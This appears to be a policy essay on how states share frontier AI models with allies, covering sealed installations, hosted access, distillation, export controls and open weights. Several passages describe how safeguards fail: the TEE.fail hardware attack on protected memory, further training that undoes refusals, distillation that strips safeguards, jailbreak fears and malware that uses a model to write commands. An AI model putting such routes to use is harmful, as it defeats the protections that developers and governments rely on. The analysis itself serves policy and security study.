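A giver can also put the model in the ally's own building and try to keep the ally from reading the weights. It encrypts the weights so that they are useless without a secret key. The ally installs servers whose processors and AI chips each contain a unique secret built in at the factory. When a server starts, its chips produce a signed report of what they are and what software they have loaded. The giver's software checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. If the report is in order, the giver's software sends the key, encrypted so that only those chips can decrypt it. The chips then decrypt the weights inside a protected area of memory and run the model. The approved software releases the model's answers but never the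 weights.

If everything works, nobody at the ally's site can see the model's weights, and the giver doesn't see the ally's questions. The giver can issue keys that expire after, say, a month, and switch the model off by not renewing them. This can work on a network with no internet connection if somebody carries in each new key, but the server then needs a clock that the ally can't turn back. The ally has to trust that the renewals will keep coming and that the sealed software contains nothing harmful. The giver has to trust the chipmaker, and trust the ally not to open up the hardware.

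Some of the technology for sharing a model without handing over its weights is already on sale. Nvidia has built protected memory into its data-centre chips since the H100. In 2025 Google began offering its Gemini models for use in customers' own data centres, including isolated ones. Nvidia's technology protects both the weights and users' questions. Google named Singaporean government agencies among the early customers.

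The protection is much weaker against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company described an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment costing under $1,000, they read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory and recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD processors. This also let them get around the protection on Nvidia's chips. Intel and AMD say their technology isn't meant to stop such physical attacks.

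A sealed installation should do a lot to stop a remote hacker or a show-off employee like the one who leaked Mistral's model. It should do much less to stop an ally's intelligence service that has decided to extract the weights, because the ally's government would have the servers to itself for years. If sealing cuts the chance of a leak to 8%, the gain from sharing is 45 and the loss from a leak is 300, the expected net gain is 45 − 0.08 × 300 = 21.

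### A weaker version made for export

States have long sold allies less than their best equipment. American law has barred exports of the F-22 fighter since the late 1990s, while many allies fly the F-35. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) expects a similar hierarchy for AI, in which the closest allies get better models sooner. It also points out that a fighter is largely fixed once delivered, whereas a host can keep changing what a model does and who may use it.

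A developer can provide an export version as a file or as a hosted service, and this choice determines who can see it and switch it off. How the developer weakens the model matters most if the ally gets the file. Training a model to refuse questions about hacking leaves most of its knowledge of hacking in the weights, and someone who has the weights can often undo the refusals with a little further training. A smaller model is safer to hand over because it never had the missing ability. Developers routinely make small versions, but nobody can yet remove one dangerous skill from a large model and be sure that it's gone. The ally has to trust that the version is as good as the giver claims, though it can test this for itself.

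The table adds two export versions to the earlier calculations. All the numbers are invented. The loss from a leak is lower for the weaker model because a thief would get less.

| What the ally gets | Gain | Chance of a leak | Loss from a leak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full file | 50 | 20% | 300 | −10 |
| A sealed installation | 45 | 8% | 300 | +21 |
| Hosted access | 40 | 2% | 300 | +34 |
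| A weaker version as a file | 25 | 20% | 100 | +5 |
| A weaker version, hosted | 25 | 2% | 100 | +23 |

### Why an ally may refuse

Hosted access ranks best in the table, but only if the ally makes full use of it. An army that plans its air defence around a model hosted in another country has a serious problem if the host cuts off access. Commercial customers lost access this way when the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from two models for 18 days in June 2026.

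An ally that expects this might use the model only for work it could do without it. If that cuts the giver's gain from 40 to 15, hosted access is worth 9, and the sealed installation, at 21, looks better. Chicago Policy Review warns that broad or unpredictable restrictions could push allies to build their own models or turn to China. It proposes that the United States tell allies in advance what would lead to a cutoff and how they are protected against an abrupt one. In return, allies would accept common security standards and limits on onward transfer. Such a promise would help, but a government frightened enough will probably break it. A giver could also let the ally keep a copy of a weaker model as a fallback, though the ally may already have one, since it can download an open model some months behind the best.

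The host can also learn a great deal from the questions it receives. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers. One user, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance camera data tracking a single person. Another request exposed working passwords for a Russian government database. These users thought they were using a Chinese model, but an American company was reading what they typed. A host would similarly learn from an ally's questions which ports the ally considers vulnerable and which of its neighbours it is watching.

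The technology behind sealed installations can also protect the ally, by hiding its questions from the company that runs the servers. Apple's Private Cloud Compute service, for example, answers requests from iPhones and is designed so that Apple can't read them. But this also prevents the host from checking the questions for misuse, which many givers would want to do.

Finally, the host can make the model worse without saying so. In September 2026, American security agencies advised AI companies to do this to users they suspect of distillation. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), companies can switch such users to a less capable model without notifying them, and can alter the answers in confirmed cases. An ally cannot be sure that a host would never do the same to it during a dispute. The ally could ask the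 same test questions every day and check whether the answers get worse, but a host that recognised the test could answer it properly and degrade its other answers.

### What leaks through the answers

Hosted access protects the weights, but users can still copy some of the model's ability through distillation. CNAS describes four ways a developer can use a stronger model to train a weaker one: writing new training examples, supplying step-by-step reasoning for the weaker model to imitate, removing errors from training data, and grading the weaker model's attempts. Grading passes on the stronger model's judgement even if the weaker model never sees the stronger model's answers.

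In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, so that it learns to behave like the stronger one on the kinds of questions the developer asked. The developer doesn't get the weights, the original training data or abilities that its questions never drew out, and it still needs a decent model to start from and chips to train it. It also has to repeat the process to keep up with new releases. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* says that when the company released a new model during a distillation campaign by the Chinese developer MiniMax, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Closing the developer's accounts stops further distillation, but the developer keeps what its model has already learned.

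Anthropic says the safeguards that prevent misuse of Claude don't carry over to a model distilled from it. In its experiments, a distilled model could become more dangerous in biology or hacking even when the answers used to train it contained little about either, because general reasoning helps with both. If that's right, a host can't prevent this by refusing to answer dangerous questions.

Companies have disclosed very large campaigns. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In September, it attributed about 190 million to five companies: more than 151 million to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July, and smaller numbers to Zhipu and Xiaomi. Some of the increase may reflect better detection.

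These are one company's counts of what it says its competitors did. Nobody has independently verified such figures, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October 2026 by the Special Competitive Studies Project, another Washington think tank. ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports that China's commerce ministry denies the accusations and says the United States has "extensively distilled Chinese models".

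How much the Chinese models gained from distillation is even harder to establish. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes distillation as core to the companies' strategy. CNAS agrees that it matters a lot, and argues that such expensive campaigns would be "a remarkable strategic error" if they weren't working. But CNAS also explains that nobody can measure the benefit, because researchers would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and they have neither the model nor the data. Chinese models do better on coding and science tests than on abstract puzzles. Distillation might produce this pattern, but the developers may simply have concentrated on work that makes money.

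One of CNAS's comparisons seems too strong. CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, and says that even a third of this would exceed by orders of magnitude the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples used to train DeepSeek's R1 model. A third would be 8 to 21 times as much, or about one order of magnitude. The exchanges were also split very unequally, and SCSP's breakdown attributes about 150,000 of them to DeepSeek. If those were of average length, they contained roughly 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens, less than R1's examples. The volumes Anthropic reported in September are large enough that this objection no longer matters much for the more recent models.

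The giver can also include the risk of distillation in this calculation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone with access through the ally distils the model, and that the giver then loses 100, a third of what it would lose if the file leaked. The total for hosted access falls from 34 to 24. If the chance is 50%, the total is −16, and the giver should withhold even access. An ally's ministries would risk losing their own access by distilling the model, so 10% seems closer for them than 50%. If the public can already buy access to the model, a distiller doesn't need the ally, so sharing adds almost nothing to this risk.

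Distillation is a bigger worry when the giver has kept the model secret, but a secret model also has few users, and the host can vet and monitor them. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts on its Mythos 5 model, which the general public can't use. It also says that Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from the more heavily guarded Fable model and switched to models whose safeguards Zhipu considered weaker.

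### When the answer is itself an export

A host that keeps the weights at home may still be exporting military technology. American law controls technical information about weapons based on its content, whether an engineer or a model wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests by the Law Reform Institute, a research group, on models from four leading American developers. The testers asked about several categories of military equipment without trying to trick the models. In at least one category, each model produced information that would probably need an export licence. The testers didn't build anything from the answers, so the accuracy of the answers is unknown.

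A Just Security article concludes that the company running the model is probably the exporter of its answers, and that it could be liable even if a user tricked the model. The company often can't tell whether it needs a licence. The same answer may need no licence if the user is a Canadian in Canada, need one if the user is a South African in the United States, and be forbidden if the user is a Russian in Russia. Much of what a model writes is already public and therefore exempt, but a model can combine public facts into something nobody has published. When the article appeared, the responsible agencies had issued no authoritative guidance.

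The rules also treat the service and its answers differently. CNAS notes that the US Commerce Department doesn't currently count running a model for a customer over the internet as a controlled item. An American company might therefore need a licence to provide a particular answer but not to offer the service. China's proposed export licences would also exempt online services.

An agreement between governments could remove much of the uncertainty by naming the users and licensing whole subjects in advance. It would be harder to enforce for a sealed installation, where the state sharing the model doesn't see the answers. Recipients can also copy the answers as easily as any other file.

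### NATO's cyber effects

NATO members already share the results of secret software without sharing the software. In the *Brussels Summit Declaration* (2018), they agreed on how to use "sovereign cyber effects, provided voluntarily by Allies" in the alliance's operations. Such an effect might be a radar network shutting down for an hour. Breaking Defense (2018) reported that the German general who ran NATO's new cyber centre said the alliance itself would not carry out offensive cyber operations.

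NATO C2COE's *Shortread on Sovereign Cyber Effects Provided Voluntarily by Allies*, from a NATO-accredited centre that studies military command, describes how a NATO commander can ask a member state for a cyber effect. The member decides case by case whether to provide it and, if it agrees, plans and carries out the operation itself. It hands over no tools or forces, and the commander gets no authority over its people. The arrangement is still in use; NATO (2026) said in a July statement that it had strengthened its framework for integrating cyber effects.

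A state could share a secret hacking model on the same terms, by running it for an ally and handing over only the result. The ally would depend on the giver even more than with hosted access, because it would need the giver's agreement each time it wanted the model run. A NATO commander can't be certain of getting an effect on the day it is needed, so may have to plan an attack that works without it.

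A state that never shares a hacking tool can still expose it by using it, since the target may be able to study the attack. Symantec thought Buckeye might have copied the NSA's tools this way. A model's weights are safer, because a victim might recover code the model wrote but couldn't work out the weights from it.

### Ukraine's battlefield data

Ukraine has millions of labelled pictures of tanks, guns and soldiers, filmed by drones in combat, which its allies badly want and could easily copy. In March 2026 its government opened this material to partners for training AI models, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*. Interfax-Ukraine's *Cabinet launches project providing access to battlefield data* (2026) quotes the prime minister calling it an experimental project. *Ukraine Becomes the First in the World to Open Access*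 (2026), from the ministry's news agency ArmyInform, reports that the ministry built a platform on which partners can train models without direct access to its sensitive databases.

Britain was the first foreign country to get access, under an agreement that the two leaders signed in Kyiv on 24 August 2026 (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). A month later, the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to apply. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) gives the terms as Ukraine's ministry described them. The companies work inside a secure perimeter and can't download the dataset, which contains more than 5 million frames. Ukraine also removes identifying details and holds the data back for a time to protect soldiers who are still fighting.

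Ukraine charges nothing for the data, but the companies must license any software they develop with it to the Ukrainian army, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, which relays a New York Times report. Ukraine therefore settles what it will get in return before anyone trains a model, which makes sense when the information being shared can be copied. It also keeps adding new footage. A company that loses access keeps its trained models, but they will gradually go out of date as battlefield equipment changes.

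This is the reverse of hosted access to a model, because the data stays in Ukraine and the trained weights presumably leave. A drone that has lost its radio link needs the weights on board, and this is one of the uses Britain asked companies to work on. The weights contain much of what the model learned from the data, and perhaps traces of the pictures themselves. Each partner has to protect the models it takes away, because they are then outside the perimeter that protects Ukraine's archive. Russia could recover the weights from a crashed drone or steal them from the manufacturer. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a hacking group it links to Russian espionage had taken a complete software development kit for a drone vision system.

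## What the United States has shared with allies and withheld from them

A government worried mainly about copying would restrict weights files but place few limits on hosted access, since someone who only gets answers has no file to pass on. The United States took roughly this approach in January 2025. In June 2026 it did nearly the opposite, cutting foreigners off from two models that they had been able to use only over a network.

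### The rule on exporting weights

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first American controls on exporting model weights, under export control code ECCN 4E091. They applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations (additions or multiplications), according to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 1 trillion parameters would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

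An exporter needed a licence to send such weights anywhere, but BIS exempted companies headquartered in 18 allied and partner countries: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan (BIS, 2025). Applications to supply anyone else faced a presumption of denial. Poland and Israel weren't on the list, although the United States sells the F-35 to both. Trusting a country with a fighter jet but not with a weights file makes some sense, because the country can't copy the jet.

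Several of the rule's provisions addressed copying. BIS warned cloud companies that weights trained for a foreign customer might end up in another country "due to their digital nature". A recipient needed a licence to pass the weights on, even within its own country, unless the next holder was also exempt. An allied company could keep the weights outside the 18 countries only at a site that met strict security standards, with vetted staff and storage devices that no other organisation used. BIS also required extra protection for any connection fast enough to carry the weights out within six months. For the 2-terabyte file assumed earlier, that is about 1 megabit per second, slower than most home internet connections. But approved data-centre operators could still sell access to models over a network.

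BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official explanation of the rule, names misuse as the main danger. BIS expected advanced models to help people develop chemical and biological weapons, attack computer networks and carry out mass surveillance. Officials would have feared these uses even if nobody could copy a model, but they controlled the model weights and not access to models as a service because weights can be copied.

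### Why BIS exempted published weights

The rule didn't cover weights that a developer had published. *The Open-Weight Paradox* quotes BIS's judgement that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". Requiring a licence for published weights would also have done little, because anyone can already download them. BIS could still have required a licence before a developer published a model for the first time, but it chose not to, and it specified that the rule's security conditions didn't prevent intentional publication.

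BIS also exempted closed models that were no more powerful than the best published one. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that the threshold would therefore rise automatically as open models improved. By the same reasoning, H, the giver's loss from a leak, counts only what the leak adds to what is already public.

Under the exemption, an American developer would have needed a licence to send its best weights to one bank in Warsaw, but could have published them for everyone, including the bank, without one. ITIF (2025), a Washington technology-policy think tank, called the different treatment of closed and open models "a glaring and counterproductive imbalance". The rule is easier to defend if the companies with the most dangerous models were unlikely to publish them anyway, which was mostly true of the leading American developers.

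The control on weights never affected anyone directly. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that BIS didn't believe any existing model met the conditions, though it expected the most advanced ones to do so soon. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

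BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule's requirements would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised to formally repeal and replace it. The administration objected to the burden on American companies and to the ranking of countries, and did not cite the copying of weights. The ranking mattered at the time mostly because it limited how many chips each country could buy.

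### Exporting American AI

*The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024), published a month before the January 2025 rule, described three strategies the United States might adopt: control, diffusion and leverage. Control would mean keeping its best AI within a small club of allies. Diffusion would mean selling American AI as widely and quickly as possible, before Chinese companies could establish themselves. Leverage would mean using access to win concessions. The rule mostly followed the control strategy.

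The Trump administration turned towards promoting AI exports. In July 2025 the president signed an order creating the American AI Exports Program, which invites groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, servers, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications for foreign buyers. The order doesn't specify whether the buyer gets a model's weights or only access to it. A package built on Google's Gemma could include the weights, since anyone can download them, while one built on ChatGPT would presumably offer only access. The packages must comply with export controls, so the programme doesn't give any company a new right to share secret weights.

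Selling access can still put a copy of the weights abroad. If an American company runs its model in a data centre in the Gulf, the weights are stored there, even if local customers never see them. Winter-Levy writes that supporters of tight control worry that a host government could steal the weights more easily or seize the data centre. He gives the example of Saudi agents who infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015 and stole sensitive information. A company can reduce this risk by serving the region from computers in the United States, but the buyer then gets a slower service and has less control over it.

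### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to show their most advanced models to the government before releasing them. The law firm HSF Kramer describes the review as voluntary, lasting up to 30 days and focused on hacking. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that a classified threshold determines which models the order covers, and that the government sees them before any other "trusted partner".

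Anthropic already had models of this kind. In April it judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for public release and offered it only to a few dozen organisations, through Project Glasswing. On 9 June it publicly released Fable 5, essentially its newer Mythos 5 model with added safeguards.

Three days later, RUSI reports, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. HSF Kramer says the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

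The government said it was worried about a possible jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards that stop a model from helping with hacking. Anthropic disputed this, saying, according to The National, that it had not received details of any such jailbreak "that led to a harmful result". At least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics wrote to Lutnick and the national cyber director to object.

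OpenAI accepted a milder limit without being ordered to. At the White House's request, it released its GPT-5.6 models in late June only to a small group of partners, and it told the government who they were. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a limited set of vetted users. On 30 June, Commerce lifted the controls on both models. By then, Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, had sued the government.

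HSF Kramer calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model. It isn't clear that the law allowed it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, says that under the letter, Anthropic needed a licence to export the models to any foreign person, and asks what legal basis there is for treating access to a hosted model as an export. The government didn't have to answer in June because Anthropic negotiated instead of going to court.

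The June 2026 order did nearly the opposite of the January 2025 rule. The rule would have let a company in London hold a covered weights file without a licence, while the order barred a British engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office from using Fable 5.

### Why restrict a model that never left?

Copyability can't be the main reason for the June order, because the users it shut out had no access to the weights. They could have distilled the models, but the government's complaint was about a jailbreak, and anyone wanting to distil Fable 5 could have done so from an American account. Copyability may partly explain the ban on foreign employees, since some of Anthropic's staff presumably have access to the weights. But the order applied to every foreign employee, including those who could only use the model as a customer would.

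Misuse is a better explanation, although it doesn't fit perfectly. An American criminal can exploit a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal can, and a foreign spy can use an American's account. A government worried only about misuse might have suspended Fable 5 for everyone until Anthropic had fixed the problem. Perhaps Commerce had no quick way to do that. Export control law gives it power over what foreigners receive, and the president had just signed an order denying any intention to license models at home. If so, Commerce singled out foreigners mainly because its legal power covered them.

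The order in which the models came back also fits a concern about misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it came back four days earlier because the government could vet its few users. If officials had mainly feared losing the weights, the number and identity of users would have mattered much less.

Copyability indirectly made the order possible. Developers host their best models partly because they don't want to lose control of the weights. Since Anthropic had kept the weights, it could cut off every customer's access in one evening and restore it 18 days later. If it had given the weights to governments in ten allied countries, Lutnick's letter would have had little effect on those governments.

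### Project Glasswing and Britain's place in the queue

Project Glasswing lets selected organisations use Mythos to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. On 2 June, the day Trump signed his executive order, Anthropic announced that it would widen access. After Commerce lifted the export controls, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported that the administration and Anthropic were continuing with the project, to which the company had planned to add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Commerce kept the power to withdraw access again.

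The European Commission was still asking to join in early July. It had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, so the United States hadn't shut it out of advanced hacking models altogether. A host can give allies different access at different times because it can add one user without trusting that user with everyone else's security.

Britain had been better placed than most allies to examine new American models. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) had spent several years building relationships with American developers and often tested their models before release. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until American reviewers had tested them. According to Mint, which relayed the report, a senior official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared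 the models with partners.

Anthropic appears to have complied. It didn't give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to some American organisations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. So the White House was asking for priority, and Britain hadn't lost access to every new model.

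The official's reason makes sense in principle. Suppose, as before, that giving one ally hosted access gains the United States 40 and adds a 2% chance of a leak that would do 300 in harm. Somebody might also use the ally's access to attack American systems, which would do 200 in harm now but only 50 after a month of repairs. Waiting a month would reduce the United States' gain by a tenth.

| Chance of an attack | Share now | Share after a month |
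|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 − 6 − 10 = 24 | 36 − 6 − 2.5 = 27.5 |
| 1% | 40 − 6 − 2 = 32 | 36 − 6 − 0.5 = 29.5 |

The giver should wait if the chance of an attack is 5%, but share at once if it's 1%. The expected loss from a leak is 6 in every case, so copying makes no difference to the choice.

The chance that an attacker would exploit AISI's access is surely closer to 1% than to 5%. AISI is a small part of the government of one of America's closest intelligence partners. Its testers might still find flaws in software that American agencies use, and each additional person who knows about an unrepaired flaw adds some risk. But Britain runs much of the same software and also needs time to repair it. The case for making AISI wait therefore seems fairly weak, unless American officials value being first for its own sake. The same official also gave the simpler reason that these are American companies.

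### Access as a bargaining tool

The United States could also be holding back access to get something from its allies. Axios describes frontier models as a new tool of American influence and quotes Trump as saying that the United States is "leading everybody by a lot". The European Union and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies for the AI industry, while the White House was still restricting their access to the best models. The June controls ended the following week.

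This is weak evidence that the June order was a bargaining move. The government attached no public demand to it, the order also cut off American customers' access, and Commerce lifted it after Anthropic, not an ally, had addressed its concerns. European governments may have joined Pax Silica for the minerals and chips. Bargaining is a more plausible explanation for what came afterwards. An ally that wants to join or remain in Project Glasswing has a reason to stay on good terms with Washington, even if no one threatens it.

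Hosted access is particularly useful for gaining influence, because the host can keep asking for favours as long as the ally wants the service, while a state that has already delivered the weights cannot. Copyability therefore gives a state that wants influence another reason to offer access and keep the weights to itself.

The drawback of using this power is that allies start looking for alternatives. RUSI reports that British companies including BAE Systems announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and that the European Commission proposed new support for computing infrastructure and European AI tools. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) point out in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and advertised that anyone could run it anywhere. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built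 on Alibaba's Qwen a day later. The Japanese laboratory Sakana promoted its own model as free from the risk of export controls.

Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was a coincidence. That may be true of the advertising, but a model like GLM-5.2 takes more than a day to train, so these developers would probably have released something anyway. Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Chinese open models went from under 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that rise must have come before June, and OpenRouter's customers may care more about price than a defence ministry does. The shutdown gave other governments a good reason to avoid American models, but these figures don't show how many acted on it.

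### The algorithms that AUKUS shares

The United States has shared trained military models with allies when the models do only one thing. In December 2023, the defence ministers of Australia, Britain and the United States, which had formed the AUKUS defence partnership in 2021, announced that they would use common AI algorithms to process data from one another's sonobuoys. These are floating listening devices that aircraft drop into the sea to detect submarines. The systems that would use the algorithms included the P-8A Poseidon, a patrol aircraft that all three countries fly.

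The ministers didn't explain how the countries would exchange the software. But an aircraft hunting submarines far out at sea can't rely on a distant server, so each air force presumably has a working copy, including the weights.

A model like this is easier to share than Mythos because a leak would do much less harm. It does only one job, whereas nobody can limit a stolen general-purpose model to one. To use this model, a thief would need sonobuoys, a way to drop them and a submarine to look for, so it would be useless to a criminal gang. A rival navy could use it to find out which sounds reveal its submarines, and might then learn to mask those sounds. That would be a serious loss, but the allies could retrain the model on new recordings.

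The United States also gains more directly, because all three countries are looking for the same submarines and it benefits when an Australian aircraft finds one. Australia can't easily turn the model against the United States, which keeps E low. Suppose sharing brings a gain of 20, the chance of a leak is still 20%, and a leak would bring a loss of 50.

20 − 0.2 × 50 = 10

The gain is less than half the general model's in the earlier example, but the total is +10 instead of −10. Copyability helps here because the partners can put the software on every suitable aircraft without building another copy or taking one from somebody else. The three governments had also shared secrets about submarines for decades, and in 2024 the United States exempted most defence trade with Australia and Britain from licensing. A country without that history might not get even a narrow model.

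### The dispute over open weights

Allies that fear another shutdown can instead use models whose weights they can download, and the United States has not decided whether its own companies should supply such models. On 24 July 2026, more than 200 companies and other organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI but not Anthropic, signed Microsoft's open letter defending open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

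The letter argues that open models make AI cheaper, increase competition and let customers control their own data. On security, it argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. It also claims that relying on a few closed models means a single failure could do great damage. The June shutdown, which the letter doesn't mention, is a fairly good example. An organisation running an open model on its own computers could have kept working.

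Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that developers cannot withdraw weights once they have published them. The letter had already conceded this, saying that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. The two sides therefore agree about copying but disagree about how to respond to it. Amodei's point matters most for a model whose dangers become clear only after release. If someone finds a serious jailbreak in a hosted model, the developer can suspend the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, whereas the developer of an open model can only warn people.

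The letter compares open models to open-source software, which many people can inspect and improve. The comparison works well for flaws that users want fixed, since they will install a corrected version, but poorly for dangerous abilities, because an attacker has no reason to replace a model that can break into networks with one that can't.

Amodei's argument is strongest for models well ahead of anything people can already download, and weaker when an equally capable model is available. If an American company publishes a model no better than GLM-5.3, attackers gain very little, but an allied government that won't use Chinese software gains a good deal. Google and OpenAI, among the letter's largest signatories, seem to accept this distinction, since they publish smaller models and keep the weights of their best ones private.

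Both sides also have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs an open model, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them on. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and free alternatives reduce what it can charge. This doesn't make either side wrong, but a government shouldn't treat their advice as neutral.

The US government has less choice than the dispute suggests. It could require American companies to get a licence before publishing their most capable weights, which BIS declined to do in 2025, but it can't require this of developers in Beijing or Paris. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if governments apply them at the right points. An American ban would keep American weights from both allies and attackers, but both could still download weights published elsewhere.

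## China's move from free release to proposed export licences

China, unlike the United States, can require a licence for weights that a company in Beijing publishes. Until October 2026 the Chinese government mostly let its companies decide whether to publish their weights, and many released their best models for anyone to download, including American competitors. On 16 October the government proposed adding the largest models to its list of restricted exports.

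### Why China let its companies publish

A state whose AI companies are behind loses little by giving up exclusive access to their models. The United States gains almost nothing from the weights of a Chinese model if it already has a better one. Publication raises p, the chance that the file reaches others, to 1, but that matters only if the resulting loss is large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that publication is worth 60 to China, costs it 10 in lost sales, and does it 30 of harm when criminals use the model.

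60 − 10 − 30 = 20

China should then allow publication, even though its main rival is certain to get the file.

Most of China's gain from releasing weights freely comes from adoption. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that Chinese companies gave up revenue by publishing their weights but won trust, a reputation and users around the world. In November 2025, for example, Singapore's national AI programme chose Alibaba's Qwen as the basis for a new version of its South-East Asian language model, after building earlier versions on American models. Singapore is a close defence partner of the United States, and China did not have to negotiate with Singapore or offer it anything.

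Creating a market for Chinese chips and cloud services is so far a weaker reason to release weights freely. A popular model that ran best on Huawei's chips would help Huawei sell them, but Huawei makes so few that most foreigners who download a Chinese model will probably run it on Nvidia's. Alibaba earns money when customers run Qwen on its cloud, but other cloud companies can offer the same weights. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) mentions that Z.ai already offers its models through Amazon.

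Publishing a model's weights also attracts unpaid help. Outside engineers find faults, make the model run faster and retrain it for new uses, and the developer can copy what works. But the developer can't choose what they change. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors.

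These are reasons for a state to permit publication, but companies mostly decided for themselves whether to publish. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in 2024 that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary advantage and that publishing helps attract talented staff. Under the same government, ByteDance kept its main Doubao models closed, and Baidu published ERNIE 4.5 but not ERNIE 5.0.

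Beijing encouraged open-source software in its 2021 five-year plan but didn't order anyone to publish a model. It also had a legal tool for stopping publication, its export-control list. According to The Straits Times, it added algorithms to that list in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the app's American business. It didn't propose adding the weights of large language models until 2026. The years of free release therefore show that Beijing tolerated the practice, but they are only weak evidence of a deliberate strategy.

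### The comparison with telecom equipment

China's earlier success with telecom equipment looks similar. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal estimated that Huawei had received up to $75 billion in state support, including loans and tax breaks. Huawei disputed the figure. Cheap finance helped Huawei undercut its competitors, and phone companies in many countries came to depend on its equipment. Free Chinese models also undercut American companies, and a government that wants foreigners to use Chinese technology has the same reason to welcome them.

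But somebody has to pay for each subsidised base station, so the cost of the policy grows with the number of customers. A developer spends the same amount on training a model however many people download it.

A downloaded model also makes its user much less dependent on the supplier than telecoms equipment does. A phone company that buys Huawei's equipment needs spare parts, repairs and software updates from Huawei. Replacing the equipment takes years, and when Britain decided in July 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks, it gave companies until the end of 2027. An organisation that runs Kimi K3 on its own servers needs nothing more from Moonshot, its developer. It could probably switch to another model in weeks or months, although it might have to repeat any retraining. China can threaten to withhold the next model, but it has no way to switch off copies that organisations already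 run.

Buying a base station doesn't teach the buyer how to make one, whereas a competitor can retrain published weights and sell the result. The telecom comparison therefore explains fairly well why free models spread, but it is a poor guide to the influence China gets from them.

### Users whom nobody decided to supply

A state that allows open release also supplies its friends' armed forces and proxies without deciding to. In July 2025, Ukraine's government computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported that hackers had emailed malware called LAMEHUG to Ukrainian officials. On a victim's computer, the malware used Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Coder to write commands that collected information about the machine and copied documents. CERT-UA attributed the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group that Western governments say belongs to Russian military intelligence.

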